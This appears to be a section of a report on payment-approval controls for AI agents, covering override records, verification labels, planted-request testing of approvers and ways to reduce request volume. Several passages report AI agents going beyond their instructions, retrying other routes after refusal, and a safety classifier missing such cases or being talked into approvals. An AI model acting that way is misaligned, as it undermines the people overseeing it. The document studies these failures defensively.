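On balance, a company should hold any payment to a new, unverified account and let only a second person with specific authority, not the ordinary approver, override the hold. The rule should be narrow. When Hossain and colleagues removed the user's own restriction from their monitor, so that it reacted to sensitive actions in general, it caught 30 of 80 multi-step violations instead of 69, and false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120 cases. "No release to an account not verified for this supplier" is therefore a better rule than "stop risky payments". If the callback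 succeeded but the payee check is missing, as in the second Norden screen, the system should only show a warning. No one has compared these arrangements in tests with finance staff, so this recommendation rests on the scripted tests and the arithmetic.

An override should leave a record that investigators can use:

- the field, its exact value and its status when the person decided;
- the checks that staff attempted and what happened;
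- the reason, in the person's own words;
- who asked for the override, who granted it, and when;
- a copy of the screen.

Cloudflare's sample table for logging approvals covers part of this. It stores the decision, the person, the time and a reason, but the reason is optional, and the code passes on the word "Approved" when the approver gives none. The sample's button also identifies every approver as "admin". A company would have to change all of that before it could use the log to explain why somebody paid an unverified account. AWS recommends recording the reviewer, the times, the decision and the rationale, and normally blocking the action if nobody responds in time.

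An override permits one payment but doesn't change the field's status. The account ending in 4471 stays "not checked", and nobody may copy it into the supplier record as if Norden had confirmed it. Otherwise the next invoice with that account would match the record, and the account would appear verified without having been checked.

### Too many labels

A screen with six statuses is busier than one with three reassuring sentences, and a batch of 171 payments would have more than a thousand statuses. Google's experience with Chrome supports this objection. In 2015, Garron and Palmer announced the removal of a warning triangle, partly so that users would have fewer security states to learn. In 2023, Google decided to replace the padlock with a neutral icon. TechSpot reported that more than 95% of pages loaded in Chrome on Windows used encrypted connections by then, so the padlock appeared almost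 everywhere.

Chrome can always detect whether a connection is encrypted, so it can display a warning on every unencrypted page, and the absence of a warning means the connection is encrypted. But a payables system often can't determine who owns an account, so a missing label on an approval screen would be ambiguous.

The screen can still use fewer labels without creating that ambiguity. Verified fields can appear in small, plain type, with details on request, while unverified critical fields appear beside the button. If a company finds four states too many, it can merge "not checked" with "check unavailable", because neither gives the approver a result. It should never merge either with "verified". Google's 2015 change followed the same principle by grouping partly secure pages with insecure ones.

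### When "verified" is wrong

A more serious objection is that a wrong "verified" label may do more harm than no label at all. An approver who sees no label might call Norden, but one who sees "Verified" has no reason to. Suppose the screen wrongly marks a share *q* of frauds as verified, and approvers accept all of these. Of the frauds correctly marked as unverified, they miss a share *m*. Then

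> share of frauds missed = q + (1 − q) × m

If approvers would miss half of all frauds without labels and *m* is 20%, the labels help as long as *q* is below 37.5%. These figures are invented, but this example illustrates that imperfect labels can still be useful. Once a company blocks unverified accounts, *m* falls to nearly zero, and almost every remaining loss comes from a wrong label.

*q* is easy to misjudge because it concerns frauds, not payments in general. If ten of 10,000 payments are fraudulent and the screen marks every payment as verified, 99.9% of its labels are right and *q* is 100%. Thieves also have reason to seek out the check that is easiest to pass. *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found this kind of selection among websites that displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a certification company. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*,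 also by Edelman, reports that among more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of the certified ones were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. Edelman attributes this to lax certification, which attracted the sites that most needed to look honest. The trustworthiness ratings came from a service that Edelman discloses he advised. A website seal also differs from a bank's check, but a thief choosing how to present a new account has much the same incentive.

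Regulators have also objected to loosely granted labels. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the social network X 120 million euros for three breaches of the EU's Digital Services Act, one of which concerned the blue checkmark. The Law Society of Ireland's *X's €120 million fine a first under DSA* (2025) reports the Commission's finding that anyone could pay for "verified" status without X meaningfully verifying who was behind the account. The decision sets no rule for a company's internal payment screens, but it shows that a label can still say "verified" after the check behind it has been dropped.

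The best reply to the objection is to make wrong labels rarer and easier to correct. The five conditions for verification exclude the most likely errors, including treating two matching documents from one sender as verification. Lodderstedt and colleagues also say that software should ignore verified claims that cite a set of rules it doesn't recognise. A payables system should likewise display "not checked" when it receives a result from an unfamiliar kind of check.

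A company can also test the wording of its labels automatically. Before running the archive experiments, Jeffries used a simple program to examine 80 tool messages, half of which left out the limits of a search. The program flagged all 40 incomplete messages and none of the complete ones. A similar program could reject any status message that says "verified" without naming the check and its source. It would not catch a check that gave the wrong answer, so staff would still need to examine some of the results.

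When someone discovers a faulty check, the identifiers in the record limit the damage. If an employee logged callbacks without making them, the software can find every field that depended on those callbacks, return each to "not checked", and list the affected payments that the company has already released.

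## Testing the screen and managing the number of requests

An approver who reads the redrawn Norden screen will see that nobody has called Norden, but after two hundred requests in a week, they may look only for the approve button. People stop reading prompts they see often, and they tend to miss problems that rarely occur. A company can use planted requests to measure this effect on its staff, and it can send staff fewer requests.

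### What a 97% approval rate means

The best recent figures on approval rates come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. If three of every 100 commands are bad, a perfect approver approves 97%. Someone who refuses three of every 100 at random also approves 97%, but on average catches only 3% of the bad ones. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know which commands deserved refusal. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They therefore don't approve everything,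 though they may reject some plans just to get different ones.

Habit seems to affect how people review requests. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Some users switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had allowed actions to run without asking. Because these reports cover only cases of damage, they can't show how often automatic approval goes well.

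Anthropic also describes an experiment in which the right answer was known. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced the text of one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if a tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

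Anthropic published this article to explain why it was making automatic review the default, and the testers weren't risking their own code. The article doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so the 13.6% can't be compared with an approval rate for legitimate commands. The decline may also be partly because people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. Even so, 13.6% is low enough that a company shouldn't assume its own approvers read what they approve.

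### Why people miss rare problems

In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that they missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later studies found the same effect with baggage scans, road hazards and medical images.

Experts at work also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's breast screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session and missed 12%, with cancer present in half the cases. The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways, but the radiologists presumably had more reason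 to be careful in the clinic.

The cause appears to be that people want more evidence before they report a problem. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people leaned strongly towards answering "nothing there", by 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change significantly. Small studies reported the largest shifts, so the average may be too high. The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. Approvers rarely get feedback this quickly, so their shift may be smaller.

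Inattention may explain part of the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) periodically asked 60 people whether they had been thinking about the search. Mind wandering accounted for most of the effect in most of their analyses.

If the warning is beside the button, an approver doesn't have to search for an unverified account, so the figures for image searches may not apply. But even with a clearer screen, an approver can see "Not checked" and still decide that it is probably fine because it was fine the last 300 times.

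### A test with planted requests

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends "habituation testing", in which reviewers receive incorrect proposals that the software blocks before they can have any effect. If approval has become a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the company's policy claims. For payments, a test could use four kinds of request:

| Planted request | What the approver sees | Right response |
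|---|---|---|
| False summary | The agent's text reads "Bank details confirmed", but the account is marked "Not checked" | Call the supplier or refuse |
| Missing check | The account is marked "Not checked", with no reassuring text | Call the supplier or refuse |
| Wrong "verified" label | The account is marked "Verified", but the record shows a callback to the number in the email | Refuse and report the label |
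| Proper request | Every required check passed, and the records support this | Approve |

Comparing approvers' responses to false summaries and to missing checks would show how the agent's reassuring sentence affects them, because the account is equally unchecked in both cases. A test case with a wrong label needs a clue that the approver can find. Without one, approving is reasonable, and the test measures the software more than the approver. Some legitimate requests should contain a new account that a real callback procedure has confirmed. Otherwise an approver could get a perfect score by refusing every new account.

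No planted request may release money. The software can give each one a hidden mark and refuse to send any marked payment to the bank. As a backup, the payee account should belong to the company. The suppliers should be invented, with telephone numbers on file that reach the testing team, so that a callback doesn't confuse a real supplier. Evans and colleagues similarly used fictitious patient names and blocked official reports on the planted cases. Their radiologists had agreed to take part but didn't know which cases were planted, which would also be a fair arrangement for approvers.

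If the company already holds payments to unverified accounts, ordinary approvers can't release them, so the false summaries and missing checks should go to the person who can override the hold. Ordinary approvers should receive similar requests about fields that only produce a warning.

The company should report the unsafe and legitimate approval rates together, along with the time per decision. After a random selection of decisions, it should also hide the screen and ask approvers which fields somebody had checked. Asking earlier would remind people to look. An approver who refuses the Norden payment over its price but believes someone had verified the account has made the right decision by luck.

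Testing may make people more careful. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mixed extra trials containing a target into a search task and told people afterwards where the target was. In one experiment, detection of the other, rare targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. This is a good reason to keep planting requests, but the measured detection rate may be higher than the rate before testing began. In another experiment, people got no better at finding a kind of target that never appeared in the extra trials. A company that plants only requests with changed bank details should therefore not expect its approvers to notice more duplicate invoices.

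### How many planted requests are enough

Suppose the company expects an unsafe approval rate *p* of about 25% and wants a 95% interval of 5 percentage points either side. The number of bad requests it has to plant is

> n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin² = 3.84 × 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 288

This assumes that the results are independent, which they won't be if the same people judge many requests. If 12 approvers judge 24 requests each, and a tenth of the variation comes from differences between approvers, the 288 results carry about as much information as

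> 288 ÷ (1 + 23 × 0.1) ≈ 87

independent ones. The margin then widens to about 9 points. Adding approvers helps more than giving each approver additional requests.

A test with no failures can also mislead. If approvers approve 5% of bad requests, they still have about a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of rejecting all 60 planted ones, so the true failure rate could still be near 5%. To rule out a rate above 1% with about 95% confidence, the company would need about 300 planted requests without a failure.

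These numbers are hard to reach without making fraud look common. Evans and colleagues kept cancers at about 1% of cases. At that rate, a company with 10,000 requests a year could plant about 100 bad ones annually and would need nearly three years to reach 288. It could compare two screens more quickly in a separate session where half of the requests are bad, but that would probably make both screens look better than they are in daily use, as the laboratory did for the radiologists. The company would still need the slow test to learn how approvers perform at their desks.

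### What the rates mean when fraud is rare

Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are fraudulent. The table applies the rates that Hossain and colleagues measured for their simplest and best screens.

| Screen | Unsafe approval rate | Frauds paid | Wrongful refusal rate | Proper requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 5.5 | 8.3% | About 830 |
| Organised by effect | 24.2% | 2.4 | 14.2% | About 1,415 |

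The better screen prevents about three more frauds but causes about 580 more wrongful refusals, or roughly 190 for each fraud stopped. If sorting out a refusal costs 50 euros, the savings exceed the cost of the extra work when the average fraud is more than about 9,500 euros. A fraud the size of the Norden invoice is well above that amount, but many small frauds would fall below it.

With either screen, only about one in 190 refusals stops a fraud, so approvers could learn to ignore the screen's warnings, as they might ignore false mismatches from payee checks.

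These rates come from a laboratory test in which half of the requests were unsafe, so they may not apply to a company. If rarity affects approvers as it affects people searching images, a real company would pay more fraudulent requests and wrongly refuse fewer legitimate ones than the table suggests. The calculation still shows how a small change in the legitimate approval rate can create hundreds of extra cases. A company should repeat it with rates from its own planted requests.

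### Sending approvers fewer requests

| Method | What the company gives up |
|---|---|
| Release low-risk payments automatically | Any human review of a fraud that the rules classify as low-risk |
| Group payments into one decision | Attention to each payment, and the ability to delay one without delaying the rest |
| Limit requests per hour | Speed, especially near a payment deadline |
| Route each request by its unverified field | One person's view of the whole payment |

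Automatic release saves the most work. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests deciding which actions can skip human review based on how much harm they could do and whether they can be undone. In programming, a company can confine an agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that this reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. Payments can't stay in a sandbox, because their purpose is to move money out. The nearest equivalent is a list of verified accounts with a spending limit.

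Mistakes in the rules can cancel the benefit. Suppose the company automatically releases 9,000 of the 10,000 requests, including two of the ten frauds. Approvers using the better screen would refuse only about 140 proper requests instead of 1,415. But the company would pay the two released frauds, and at the same unsafe approval rate approvers would pay 1.9 of the other eight, for a total of 3.9 instead of 2.4. To keep the total at 2.4, approvers would have to miss only about 5% of the frauds they see. A lighter workload might make them more careful, but nobody has shown an improvement that large.

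An AI reviewer has the same weakness. When Anthropic tested its classifier for Claude Code, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly counted something the user had said as permission. A payments classifier might similarly treat approval of last month's Norden invoice as approval of this one. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages before the classifier reads the record, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It also advises against using the classifier in place of careful human review of high-stakes systems. These limits are another reason to use fixed rules to determine which payments to release automatically.

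Grouping works best for payments whose critical fields are all verified. One unverified account in a batch of 171 is easy to overlook, so the software should remove that payment and present it separately. The higher rejection rate for Claude's plans might mean that people look harder at fewer, larger decisions, but this may not apply to batches of invoices, since they aren't proposals to discuss, as plans are.

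Rate limits protect approvers from floods of requests, and Kodathala and colleagues included such floods in their simulations. The limits should also cover repeated attempts. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents often look for another way after a refusal. Anthropic stops its agent and hands control to a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. A payment system needs a separate path for urgent requests, or an attacker could use up the limit and delay genuine payments. The limit should apply to each approver's workload as well as to each agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks and tracking how their acceptance rates change with fatigue.

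**Routing by unverified field** uses the four field states to decide who receives a request. A request involving a new account goes to the person who makes callbacks, and one with a missing goods receipt goes to the warehouse. Each person gets a question they can answer instead of a general request to approve. Payments firms already use related signals, such as payment size, unfamiliar activity and conflicting information, to help decide when a person steps in, according to PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval*.

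Routing is the best starting point for the Norden case because it sends the unverified account to someone who can call the supplier. But a wrong "verified" label can keep a bad payment away from the person who would have checked it. One final approver should therefore see all the statuses together for any large payment or newly verified account. The company should also send planted requests through every route, including automatic release, because a test of approvers alone would miss any fraud that never reaches them.
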